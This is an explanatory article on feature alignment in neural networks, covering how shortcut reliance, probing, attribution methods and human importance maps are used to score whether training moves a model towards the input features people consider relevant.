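# Feature alignment in neural networks: how training changes the input features a model uses, compared with those that matter to humans

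## What does it mean for a network to use an input feature?

Feature alignment in neural networks is the degree to which a network's output depends on the same input features that matter to people. Input features are parts of the input, such as the pixels or regions of an image, the words of a text, or the columns of a table. A network can reach the right answer from evidence a person would use or from something else that usually accompanies the right answer, and training can shift which of these it relies on. The difference shows in the network's output when the two kinds of evidence point to different answers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, describe pneumonia-detection networks that relied on metal tokens in the X-ray images, which differed from hospital to hospital.

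In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a simple test to see which parts of a photograph affected an image classifier's output. They slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball and recorded the output at each position. For most positions, the top label stayed "pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of that label dropped sharply, and with the ball still in view the top label became "tennis ball". A second classifier could label the same photograph correctly for a different reason, changing its answer only when the square covered the background. For either classifier, this test alone cannot show whether training moved the model towards the features it uses or whether its output depended on them from the start.

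A network turns its input into an output using its parameters, which are often many millions of numbers. These start at random values (the random initialisation), and training changes them step by step until the outputs fit the labels of the training examples. Many networks are trained twice, first on a large general dataset (pretraining) and then on a smaller one for the task at hand (fine-tuning). A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one point during training.

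Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and passes information between them. Its training history is typical. It had been pretrained on a large set of labelled photographs and fine-tuned on a 1,000-class set before Huang and Chang fine-tuned it again to count black shapes on a grid, keeping the checkpoint after 250 passes through the data. For this network, "before training" could mean the random start, the pretrained model or the photograph classifier. The choice can matter a great deal. With 30 training images per class from Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, Zeiler and Fergus's network design reached 46.5% accuracy from a random start and 86.5% with pretrained layers.

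### Present, decodable, relied on

Three claims about a feature are easy to confuse. The first is that it is present in the input, as when a photograph contains a face. The second is that it is decodable, meaning that someone who inspects the network's internal activity can tell that a face is there. The third is that the output depends on it, so that changing the face changes the output. The network relies on the feature only if the third claim is true. The feature that produces the strongest internal response may not be the one that most affects the output. In another of the 2013 test pictures, text on the side of a car produced the strongest response in the network's fifth layer, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

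The usual tool for decoding is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a frozen network to predict some property of the input. A high probe score does not show that the network has learned to use that property. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) fed images of large letters made up of small copies of another letter to AlexNet, an older image network, with its parameters still random. Probes on the last convolutional layer identified the large letter and the small one, each with more than 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. The network was untrained, so it could not have learned to use letter shapes. After it was trained to identify one of the two letters, that letter became easier to decode and the other became harder, though probes still identified the other letter with above-chance accuracy.

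Kirichenko and colleagues' bird experiments show the difference between decodability and reliance most clearly. Their main dataset, Waterbirds, consists of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water scenes, and the scene matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. The scene is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not for the reason the task intends. A network trained on a variant where the scene always matched the bird got only 38.4% right in its worst group of test pictures, where each group was a combination of bird type and scene. The same network scored 94% when plain grey replaced the scene. It could recognise the birds, but when a scene was present, it often relied on the scene instead.

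They then took a network trained on the 95% version, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on a small set of pictures in which birds and scenes were balanced. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, since the scene helps on pictures like those in the training set. Every activation below the last layer was identical before and after, so a probe could decode the same information there both times, even though the network now relied less on the scene.

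The intended feature is not always available for a better last layer to use. In another of their datasets, the shortcut was a simple handwritten digit and the intended feature was a small photograph of a car or a truck. When the digit always predicted the label, the vehicle could no longer be decoded with high accuracy.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) decoded information from BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence, and then erased it. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet erasing this information from the activity that feeds the word-prediction layer barely changed BERT's accuracy on visible words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing fine-grained part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while erasing the same number of random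 directions cut it to 56.5%.

Elazar and colleagues point out that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries, so the result applies to only one stage of the network. The erasure was also imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random erasure did more damage than the original method in two of three cases, a problem that newer methods avoided.

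A network can also use a feature that a probe reads poorly. Huang and Chang copied a network's internal activity on one picture into its run on another and checked whether its count changed. In the last layers, probes could read the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches had no effect. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, but copying a single patch could change the answer. The pictures were artificial and the copying covered only 20 pairs, but that is enough to show that such cases exist.

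More recently, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared the 100 internal directions in a language model that a probe for truth weighted most heavily with the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. The lists shared 12 directions. Erasing shared directions flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, while erasing an equal number that mattered only for the probe flipped about 6%.

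A network can rely on a feature to different degrees, which its top label may not show. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto more or less unsuitable backgrounds. In some cases, which they call "found-but-lost", many patches inside a vision transformer point to the right object, but the final answer is wrong. The right class was still among the top five in 98.7% of these cases, typically in second place, so the evidence from the object probably raised the score of its class, but not by enough. Their broader results also suggest that the models use both object and context. Taking objects out of their natural surroundings lowered accuracy by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points, and backgrounds with no object still led to the right class 13.3% of the time on average over six models, compared with 0.1% for a random guess among 1,000 classes.

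### Three ways to estimate reliance

So it makes sense to ask how much each feature contributes to a score, not only whether it decides the label. Attribution methods estimate each input feature's contribution to one output as a number, called its attribution. When the input is an image, the attributions laid over it form a saliency map. We write $S(x)$ for the network's score for one class on the input $x$, and $x_i$ for the $i$-th feature of $x$.

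The **input gradient** is the rate at which the score changes when the feature changes very slightly:

$$\text{gradient}_i = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using gradients of class probabilities to explain single decisions. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image networks. They reasoned from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. Near any given image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and the gradient gives that function's weights. They used only the size of the gradient, not its sign. They also used the raw class score instead of the probability, because a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

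**Occlusion** is the grey-square test as a formula. Replace the feature with some neutral value $b_i$ and subtract the new score from the old:

$$\text{occlusion}_i = S(x) - S(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } b_i)$$

This is the closest of the three to the definition of reliance, because it changes the feature itself. It is also slow, since each feature needs its own run of the network, so in practice people cover patches instead of single pixels. The size of the patch affects the result. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the map concentrated on the main subject of the photograph only with the larger patches.

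**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, starts from a whole baseline input $b$, for instance a black image. It moves in a straight line from $b$ to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(b + t(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

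These attributions add up exactly to the difference in output between the input and the baseline:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = S(x) - S(b)$$

This is because, at each small step along the line, the score changes by the sum over all features of the feature's gradient times its step. Adding up these changes gives the total change, and the formula divides that total among the features. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough.

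We can compare the three in a model with two features, which scores a picture for "pomeranian" as $S = 3x_1 + x_2$. Here $x_1$ is the amount of dog's face in the picture and $x_2$ is the amount of lawn. A picture with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 5$ scores 8.

| Method | Face | Lawn | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3 | 1 | no set meaning |
| Occlusion, baseline (0, 0) | 8 − 5 = 3 | 8 − 3 = 5 | 8 |
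| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 × 3 = 3 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 8 |
| Occlusion or integrated gradients, baseline (0, 4) | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The gradient ranks the face as three times as important as the lawn, while occlusion and integrated gradients with a zero baseline rank the lawn higher. Both rankings are valid, because the gradient measures the effect of adding a little more face or lawn, and the other two methods measure what the face and lawn in this picture added compared with having none. Ancona and colleagues make the same point with money. An investment of 1,000 dollars that grows tenfold earns a better return than one of 100,000 dollars that grows by 5%, but the larger investment still supplies most of the final capital.

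In the last row of the table, the baseline is the lawn value of a typical dog photograph, assumed to be 4. The lawn's share then drops to 1 and the ranking flips again, even though the model and the picture are the same. Any claim that a network relies more on the face than on the background therefore needs a stated baseline. Sometimes the choice of baseline hardly matters. When Bersch and colleagues put objects on black, white or noisy backgrounds, accuracy differed little between the three.

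A linear model can approximate how a real network combines features. Kirichenko and colleagues found that their network's scores on Waterbirds pictures were close to the score for the bird alone plus the score for the scene alone. For linear models, Ancona and colleagues proved that occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input all agree if the baseline is zero. They also proved that for nonlinear models, none of these methods can correctly give the effect of removing every possible group of features.

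Two simple functions show how attribution methods can fail or disagree. Suppose a score equals a single feature until the feature reaches 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature has raised the score from 0 to 1. Occlusion and integrated gradients both give the correct attribution of 1. Now suppose the score is the smaller of two features, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole score of 1 to the smaller feature. Occlusion assigns 1 to each, for a total of 2, because removing either one brings the score to zero. Shapley values, which average over every order in which the features could be added, give each a half. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both add up to the correct total but divide it differently, and Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call the choice between them somewhat subjective. They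 argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its family with certain desirable properties, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer new sets of conditions that do single it out.

The words "feature" and "alignment" also appear together in work on other subjects. *Feature Learning as Alignment* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala, 2024), a paper on the theory of how networks learn, uses "alignment" to mean that a layer's weights come to line up, during training, with quantities computed from the network's gradients. This does not involve human judgement. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) calls an explanation aligned if the prediction is built directly from it, as when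 a network computes a coefficient for every pixel and adds up the results. One of the paper's networks met that condition and classified accurately, but its explanations picked out the relevant objects barely better than chance, so an explanation can be aligned in this sense and mean nothing to a person. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the present subject. It compares saliency maps with records of where people looked in the same images. The gaze records were not used in training, so any agreement arose without the networks being trained for it.

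## Which features matter to humans, and how is a network's agreement with them scored?

To compare a network with people, researchers need scores for the same input features from both. The network's scores are called attributions. The human scores make up a human importance map, which rates each pixel, region or word based on what people click on, look at, highlight or outline. An alignment score measures how well the attributions and the map agree.

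"What matters to people" can mean several things. In a photograph of a dog with a ball on a lawn, a person's eyes may go to the ball first because it is bright. The same person may point to the dog's face when asked what shows that the animal is a dog. If the face were covered, they would probably still recognise the dog from its tail and legs. If the task is to tell two breeds apart, the valid evidence may be the shape of the ears, which most people would never mention. Each of these criteria could give a different map of the important parts of the image. A network could agree closely with one map and hardly at all with another, so it matters how researchers collected theirs.

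### Games, gaze, highlights and masks

Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017), in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, collected importance maps with Clicktionary, a two-player web game. The teacher saw a photograph, and the student saw a blank square. The teacher dragged the mouse over the photograph to uncover small patches for the student, who typed guesses until one was right. New patches kept appearing under the cursor, each close to the last, so the teacher could not scatter them. Pairs did better the fewer patches they needed. A pixel's importance is the average number of patches that covered it, over all pairs. Three rounds of the game had 46, 14 and 12 players.

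*Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) replaced the student with an image network, because matching up players online was too slow for more than a few hundred images. In its game, ClickMe, the player sees a photograph with its category written above it and paints over the parts most informative for recognising that category. The network classifies the object from the painted parts alone, and the round ends when it is correct or after seven seconds. In total, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. For animals, players nearly always painted the face, even on snakes, whose faces are not prominent. For vehicles, they favoured the front, the wheels and the cockpit.

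There is little sign that playing with a network taught ClickMe players to paint what networks respond to. The 200 most frequent players got the network to answer correctly in 53.64% of rounds in the first half of their games and 53.61% in the second half. ClickMe maps also correlated at 0.59 with Clicktionary maps, though only ten images were in both games.

ClickMe maps record what people say matters, since players already know what the object is. Linsley and colleagues tested whether other people could recognise objects from the parts that players had painted. They showed 120 people partly hidden pictures and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each contained an animal. One group saw the parts that ClickMe players had painted most, and their accuracy levelled off once 6% of the pixels were visible. The other group saw the parts that ranked highest in Salicon, a dataset of mouse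 movements that approximates where people look when they have no task. Their accuracy did not level off until the full image was visible. The painted parts were therefore enough for a quick decision about animals, which is easier than naming one of 1,000 categories.

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) tried to measure more directly what people need to see to answer a question. They showed people a blurred photograph with a question such as "How many players are visible in the image?" and asked them to sharpen the regions that would help answer it. A second group then tried to answer from the partly sharpened pictures. In the best version of the task, the first group saw the answer as well as the question, and the second group scored 78.7%, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the whole photograph. The second group's score dropped to 71.2%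 when the first group could also see the original photograph, apparently because people who can see everything are worse at judging what someone else would need to see.

Even a good map of this kind shows only one sufficient region. Das and colleagues point out that if the region around a cat is enough to answer "What animal is present in the picture?", then so is any larger region that contains it. There is also no obvious smallest region, because people could still answer with random pixels blacked out. A network that recognises the cat by its tail has therefore not made a mistake, even though it would agree poorly with a map of the cat's face.

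Eye tracking records where people look, which depends heavily on what they are doing. The gaze records that Stefani and colleagues compared with saliency maps came from three tasks. For the bird photographs, 25 people with no special knowledge of birds compared two similar species, then had three seconds to classify one of them. For the photographs of faces, 20 people looked at each face for three seconds. For the chest X-rays, one radiologist read all 1,083 images. Only the bird and X-ray tasks involved a decision like the network's.

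People also look at things that they would not pick out as evidence. The Clicktionary maps correlated only weakly with the Salicon maps of the same pictures (0.14), and almost not at all with two computer predictions of where people look (0.00 and 0.03). High agreement with gaze is therefore weak evidence of agreement with what people consider important, and vice versa.

For text, researchers usually ask annotators to highlight the words that justify a label. In a negative film review, an annotator might mark "dull" and "predictable". Each word then gets a score of 0 or 1, or the fraction of annotators who marked it. Repetition is a bigger problem in text than in images. If a review calls the film "dull" in one sentence and "tedious" in the next, an annotator may mark only "dull", and a network that relies on "tedious" will seem to disagree.

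The last kind of map doesn't require anyone to judge which features are important. *Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, takes human explanations from annotations that datasets already contain. It uses the rectangles that mark the labelled object in ImageNet, a region around the mouth for deciding whether a person is smiling, and every pixel of the digit for handwritten digits. These masks show what whoever defined the task counts as valid evidence for the label, which makes them the most suitable maps for detecting shortcuts. A map of where people look when they see a water bird may well include the water, but a mask of the bird excludes it.

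A mask meant to mark the relevant parts of an image can leave out valid evidence or include irrelevant background. For example, a mask covering only a digit's own pixels leaves out the empty space that distinguishes a 3 from an 8, and a rectangle around a dog usually includes some lawn.

### How well people agree with one another

People's maps differ, so a network cannot match all of them. Researchers therefore compare the network's agreement with people to the agreement between people, called the human ceiling. Das and colleagues collected three maps for each question in their validation set and found an average rank correlation of 0.623. In ClickMe, two players' maps correlated at 0.58 on average for the same image and 0.18 for different images.

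Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, calculated the ClickMe ceiling differently. They split the players at random into two halves, averaged the maps within each half, and correlated the averages. Over 1,000 such splits, the mean correlation was 0.66. Averaging removes some individual quirks, so groups agree better than single players do. The same method gave 0.88, 0.79 and 0.85 for the three rounds of Clicktionary, where each average covers more people than in ClickMe, which has about 2.4 maps per image. Agreement was also higher among more skilled players. In the first round of Clicktionary, it was 0.94 among the pairs who needed fewer patches and 0.89 among the slower pairs.

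Fel and colleagues' alignment score is the network's average correlation with the human maps, divided by the ceiling:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\rho(a_n, h_n)}{\rho_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $a_n$ is the network's attribution map for image $n$, $h_n$ is the human map, $\rho$ is the rank correlation and $\rho_{\text{human}}$ is the ceiling. Scoring networks this way has become a standard use of ClickMe. For instance, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) use the score in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* to compare networks trained with different mixtures of two objectives.

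The score depends on which ceiling is used. A raw correlation of 0.25 is 38% of a ceiling of 0.66 but 43% of a ceiling of 0.58. A network could also exceed the ceiling, so the word is slightly misleading. Suppose each half's average map is the true average human map plus some noise, and the two halves correlate at 0.66. A network that reproduced the true map exactly would then correlate with either half at about $\sqrt{0.66} = 0.81$, or 123% of the ceiling. (This is exact for ordinary correlation and approximate for ranks.) A network that scores 100% agrees with a group of people as well as another group does, and it could still improve.

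The chest X-rays have no ceiling because only one radiologist took part. A low score on them could mean that the network differs from radiologists in general, or only from this one.

### The pull of the centre

Much of the agreement between two people arises because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so people look and paint there whatever the picture. Das and colleagues made one artificial map, highest in the centre, and used it for every picture and question. It correlated with the human maps at 0.458, which is 74% of the human ceiling. The attention maps of the most accurate question-answering network reached only 0.264. A model that predicts where people look without knowing the question reached 0.497, and its maps were very close to the centre map (a correlation of 0.877).

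To remove this effect, they discarded every human map that correlated positively with the centre map. On the remaining maps, the network's best score fell from 0.264 to 0.114, and the gaze-prediction model's fell from 0.497 to −0.063. The network now scored higher, which suggests that its maps reflected something about the question that the gaze model's did not. But the test is harsh, because people had favoured the edges or shown no preference in all the remaining maps, so any tendency towards the centre lowered a model's score. A fairer method would keep all the images and measure how much a network's map adds to the centre map.

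ClickMe has the same bias. Fel and colleagues scored the average ClickMe map against the individual maps, as if it were a network's output, and only 42 of the 84 networks they tested scored higher.

### Turning two maps into one number

In all the scores below, $a_i$ is the network's attribution for feature $i$, $h_i$ is the human importance of that feature, and $n$ is the number of features.

**Pearson correlation** measures how well a straight line relates the two sets of values:

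$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

Multiplying a map by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score. A few very large values can dominate the score.

**Spearman correlation**, the rank correlation in the formula above, replaces the values with their ranks before correlating them. If there are no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, it equals

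$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Das and colleagues chose rank correlation because a single setting can make a network's attention map more peaked or more diffuse without changing how the pixels rank. But rank correlation counts every pixel's rank equally, including the ranks of thousands of background pixels whose order is mostly noise.

**Jensen-Shannon similarity** treats the maps as probability distributions. Divide each map by its total to get $P$ for the network and $Q$ for people, and let $M$ be their average. Then

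$$\text{JSS} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

This score is 1 if the maps are identical and 0 if they have no region in common. Stefani and colleagues also use a **chi-square similarity**, $1 - \sum_i (P_i-Q_i)^2/(P_i+Q_i)$, which runs from −1 to 1. Neither formula works with negative attributions, so Stefani and colleagues set these to zero, which discards information about regions that counted against the network's answer.

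If the human map is a mask $H$, the simplest score is the **share of attribution inside the mask**:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i\in H}|a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}$$

**Overlap** needs a set of selected features instead of graded attributions. Bang and colleagues use a measure called Shared Interest. It selects the features whose attribution is above some threshold, forming a set $T$, and divides the area that $T$ and $H$ have in common by the area that they cover together:

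$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H\cap T|}{|H\cup T|}$$

The second measure, the **Pointing Game**, gives 1 if the feature with the highest attribution lies inside the mask and 0 otherwise. Explanation Alignment is the average of either measure over a dataset. The two measures complement each other because a network that relies only on a dog's nose will have low overlap with a mask of the dog but will score 1 on the Pointing Game.

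Bang and colleagues tested their scores on handwritten digits with a coloured square in the corner. One network learned from pictures where the colour always matched the digit, and another from pictures with random colours. On test pictures with matching colours, they were about equally accurate, at 99.6% and 98.1%. But the first network's most important pixel was in the coloured square in 93.7% of cases and on the digit in 4.8%. The second network's was on the digit in 69.9%.

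The overlap scores, 0.087 and 0.294, showed the same pattern, but such scores are hard to interpret on their own. The second network scored under 0.3 even though the digit was the only useful feature available to it. Its map came from input gradients, and the threshold kept only the strongest of them, which don't necessarily cover the whole digit. Whether an overlap of 0.3 is good or bad depends on the attribution method, the threshold and the mask.

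When the human data are individual fixations, the points where a person's eyes came to rest, researchers can ask how well the network's map predicts them. The **gaze log-likelihood in bits per fixation** is

$$\text{bits} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\log_2 P(u_k) - \log_2 P_0(u_k)\big]$$

where $u_k$ is the location of the $k$-th of $K$ fixations and $P_0$ is a baseline map, such as a centre map. A score of 1 means that the network's map gave the places where people looked twice the probability that the baseline gave them, on (geometric) average. The centre bias is then already in the baseline. The weakness of this score is that one fixation on a pixel with zero attribution makes it minus infinity, so the map needs some smoothing first.

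### One map, seven scores

Suppose a photograph has five regions of equal size, with these shares of importance:

| Region | Human map | Network's map |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Body | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Ball | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Lawn | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Sky | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The dog's mask covers the face and the body. To compute overlap, we select regions at least one standard deviation above the mean, so only the face is selected in the network's map. For the last row of the next table, we assume that fixations fall on the regions in the proportions of the human map, and we use a uniform baseline. The last column gives the score of a map with the same value everywhere, where we count all regions as selected.

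| Score | Network's map | Uniform map |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.93 | undefined |
| Spearman correlation | 0.00 | undefined |
| Jensen-Shannon similarity | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Chi-square similarity | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Share inside the dog | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Overlap with the dog | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Bits per fixation | −0.25 | 0 |

The Pearson correlation is close to perfect because both maps peak at the face, and that peak largely determines the correlation. The Spearman correlation is zero because the network's map ranks the other four regions in the reverse order from the human map. The network's Jensen-Shannon similarity of 0.88 is slightly lower than that of the uniform map, which contains no information about the photograph. The negative last score means that the network's map also predicts gaze worse than a uniform map, mainly because it gives so little weight to the body, where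 a fifth of the fixations fall.

These scores answer different questions, so no single one is correct, and two studies of the same network could reach opposite conclusions by using different scores. The share inside the mask is the best of them for judging whether the network relies on the dog.

The score also depends on the attribution method. For the network VGG16, Linsley and colleagues found a correlation with the Clicktionary maps of 0.33 using relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, and 0.03 using sensitivity analysis. Other studies do not use attributions. The maps from the question-answering networks were attention weights, which such networks compute as an intermediate step to weight image regions, and the 2018 ClickMe study used the strength of internal activity at each location. Neither measure directly estimates how much a network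 relies on a location, so their scores are not comparable with those from input gradients.

### High overlap without correlation

In 2026, Stefani and colleagues found an extreme disagreement between scores. They fine-tuned Vision Mamba, a type of network that reads image patches in sequence while updating an internal state, to classify chest X-rays. They then compared its attributions with the radiologist's gaze. On the test images, the Jensen-Shannon similarity was 0.82 and the chi-square similarity 0.87, the highest of any network and method in the study, but the Pearson correlation was −0.01.

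Their explanation is that the network and the radiologist attend to the same region, but that the intensities within it are unrelated. This explanation could hold only if the region covers almost the whole image. Suppose both maps are zero on one half of the image and vary independently on the other, with a standard deviation of 35% of their mean there. The chi-square similarity would be about 0.87, as in the study, but the Pearson correlation would be about 0.80, because both maps are high in one half and zero in the other. For the correlation to fall to 0.07 at the same chi-square similarity, the shared region would have to cover 99% of the image.

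A more likely explanation is that both maps were nearly flat. Two nearly flat maps have almost the same distribution, so both similarities are high, but the correlation is zero if their small variations are unrelated. In that case, a uniform map would have had similarities about as high as Vision Mamba's. Stefani and colleagues report no such comparison. They describe the network's X-ray maps as highly localised, so a few isolated bright pixels may instead have dominated the correlation. The distribution of values in the maps would show which explanation is correct. In either case, the high similarities are not good evidence that the network relies on what the radiologist looked at.

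The reported Jensen-Shannon similarity of 0.82 does not match the paper's formula, given above. With that formula, a chi-square similarity of 0.874 implies a Jensen-Shannon similarity of at least 0.93. The reported value fits a different formula, one minus the square root of the divergence, with natural logarithms. Both formulas rank maps in the same order of closeness to a given human map, but the second makes the values look lower than those from studies that use the printed formula.

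The choice of score also affects one of the study's conclusions about training. Stefani and colleagues compared two versions of another type of network, a vision transformer: one fully fine-tuned on the X-rays, and one with nearly all its pretrained parameters kept fixed. The fixed version had the higher Jensen-Shannon similarity, 0.65 against 0.48, and they conclude that keeping the pretrained parameters improves interpretability in medical images. But the fixed version had the lower Pearson correlation, −0.04 against 0.16. The fully fine-tuned version also classified images more accurately, at 81.3% compared with 73.8%.

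### What a score needs beside it

A ceiling shows how high a score could reasonably go. A null comparison is also needed to show what a map scores when it contains no relevant information.

A **uniform map**, which gives every pixel the same attribution, is the first baseline to check for Jensen-Shannon similarity, chi-square similarity and both mask scores. The share of its attribution inside a mask equals the mask's share of the image. If the rectangle around a dog fills 60% of a photograph, finding 60% of a network's attribution inside it is no evidence that the network favors the dog over the background. Correlations don't need this check because they are undefined for a uniform map.

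All the scores need a **centre map**. The average human map over other images is better than an artificial centre map because it also reflects people's habits, such as painting the upper part of an animal. It can also serve as the baseline for bits per fixation.

The most demanding of the three comparisons is with **another image's map**. This is a real human map with the usual sharpness, amount of empty background and position, and it lacks only a connection to the image being scored. In ClickMe, such maps correlated at 0.18, or 31% of the agreement between two players on the same image. Choosing the other image from the same category would be stricter still, because two portraits of dogs have their faces in similar places.

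One way to account for both the null and the ceiling is to subtract the null from the raw correlation and from the ceiling, then divide the first result by the second. With a null of 0.18 and a ceiling of 0.58, a raw correlation of 0.25 becomes $(0.25-0.18)/(0.58-0.18)$, or about 18%, instead of the 43% given by dividing by the ceiling alone. A network's null should come from pairing its own attribution maps with human maps of different images, because its maps may be sharper or more centred than human ones. Both sets of maps also need the same smoothing throughout, because blurring can raise a correlation even when two maps have little in common beyond their general position. Linsley and colleagues blurred the maps that produced the ClickMe figures of 0.58 and 0.18.

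## How is the change due to training calculated?

An alignment score measures one model at one point in time. To calculate the change due to training, researchers also need attributions from a reference model that has not had that training.

We write $a^{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's attributions on some input and $a^{\text{new}}$ for the trained model's attributions on the same input. The **delta attribution** is their difference, feature by feature:

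$$\Delta a_i = a_i^{\text{new}} - a_i^{\text{ref}}$$

This requires no human data, but the **alignment change** does. If $A(a,h)$ is the alignment score of attributions $a$ with a human importance map $h$, then

$$\Delta A = A(a^{\text{new}},h) - A(a^{\text{ref}},h)$$

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, fine-tuned a vision transformer on the Salicon maps of human attention and calculated the change in two ways. For single photographs, Knights subtracted the original network's map from the tuned network's to see where attention had grown and shrunk. For the whole dataset, Knights subtracted the original network's correlation with the human maps from the tuned network's. The network maps came from attention weights, so neither difference directly estimates a change in how much the network relies on a feature.

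### Subtracting before or after scoring

Scoring the delta attribution against the human map gives $A(\Delta a,h)$, which is different from the alignment change and can have the opposite sign. Consider an example with two features, of which only the first matters to people. The alignment score is the cosine between the attribution vector and the human map, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

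| | Attributions | Cosine with human map (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | (9, 1) | 0.994 |
| After training | (10, 3) | 0.958 |
| Difference | (1, 2) | 0.447 |

The alignment change is −0.036, but the alignment of the difference is +0.447. Training added one unit of attribution to the human-important feature, so the difference points partly towards the human map. But it added two units to the other feature, and the attributions had been almost entirely on the human-important one, so their overall alignment with the human map fell.

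For very small changes there is an exact rule. The cosine with the human map rises only if

$$\cos(\Delta a,h) > \cos(a^{\text{ref}},h)\cdot\cos(a^{\text{ref}},\Delta a)$$

In the example, the right side is 0.994 × 0.543 = 0.540, which is more than 0.447, so the rule correctly predicts that alignment falls. A model that is already well aligned with people can therefore lose alignment even when the change points towards the human map.

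The opposite can happen when training removes a shortcut. Suppose the attributions go from (9, 9) to (8, 1). Their cosine with the human map rises from 0.707 to 0.992, but the cosine of the difference, (−1, −8), with that map is −0.124. Someone who scored only the difference would conclude that training had moved the network slightly away from the human-important feature, even though attribution to the other feature fell from 9 to 1.

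The two calculations agree if the score is the share of attribution inside a mask and we convert each model's attributions to shares before subtracting. Let $\tilde a_i = |a_i|/\sum_j |a_j|$. The share inside the mask $H$ is then a plain sum, so

$$\sum_{i\in H}\Delta\tilde a_i = \text{share}^{\text{new}} - \text{share}^{\text{ref}}$$

In the first example, the human-important feature's share falls from 0.90 to 0.77, and both calculations give −0.13. The mask share is therefore a convenient score for anyone who wants both a map of the change and a single number that matches it.

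### Amounts, shares and starting points

Converting attributions to shares can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an input has four features, only the first two matter to people, and training changes the attributions from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (3, 3, 5, 5). The total on the human-important features triples, from 2 to 6, and every delta attribution is positive. But the share on those features falls from 50% to 37.5%, because the other two grew faster.

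Raw attributions depend on the scale of the network's scores. If training tripled every score, the attributions would triple too, although the network would rank the classes as before. Classifiers often become more confident during training, so growth in raw attribution on the human-important features is weak evidence that the network now relies more on them relative to other features. Shares of the total attribution avoid this problem, but they are unreliable when the total is close to zero. A network whose two attributions are 0.001 and 0.003 has shares of 25% and 75%, even if both numbers are noise.

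The change alone doesn't show which model ends up better aligned, because that also depends on where each model started. Suppose training takes model A's share on the human-important features from 0.9 to 0.6, and model B's from 0.1 to 0.4. Model A is still better aligned, but its alignment change is −0.3 and model B's is +0.3. Someone choosing which model to use probably cares more about the final level, while someone choosing a training method cares more about the change. Reporting the reference model's score along with the change makes both comparisons possible.

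A model that starts at 0.9 can gain at most 0.1, so Knights also divides the gain by the room that was left for it:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A^{\text{new}} - A^{\text{ref}}}{1 - A^{\text{ref}}}$$

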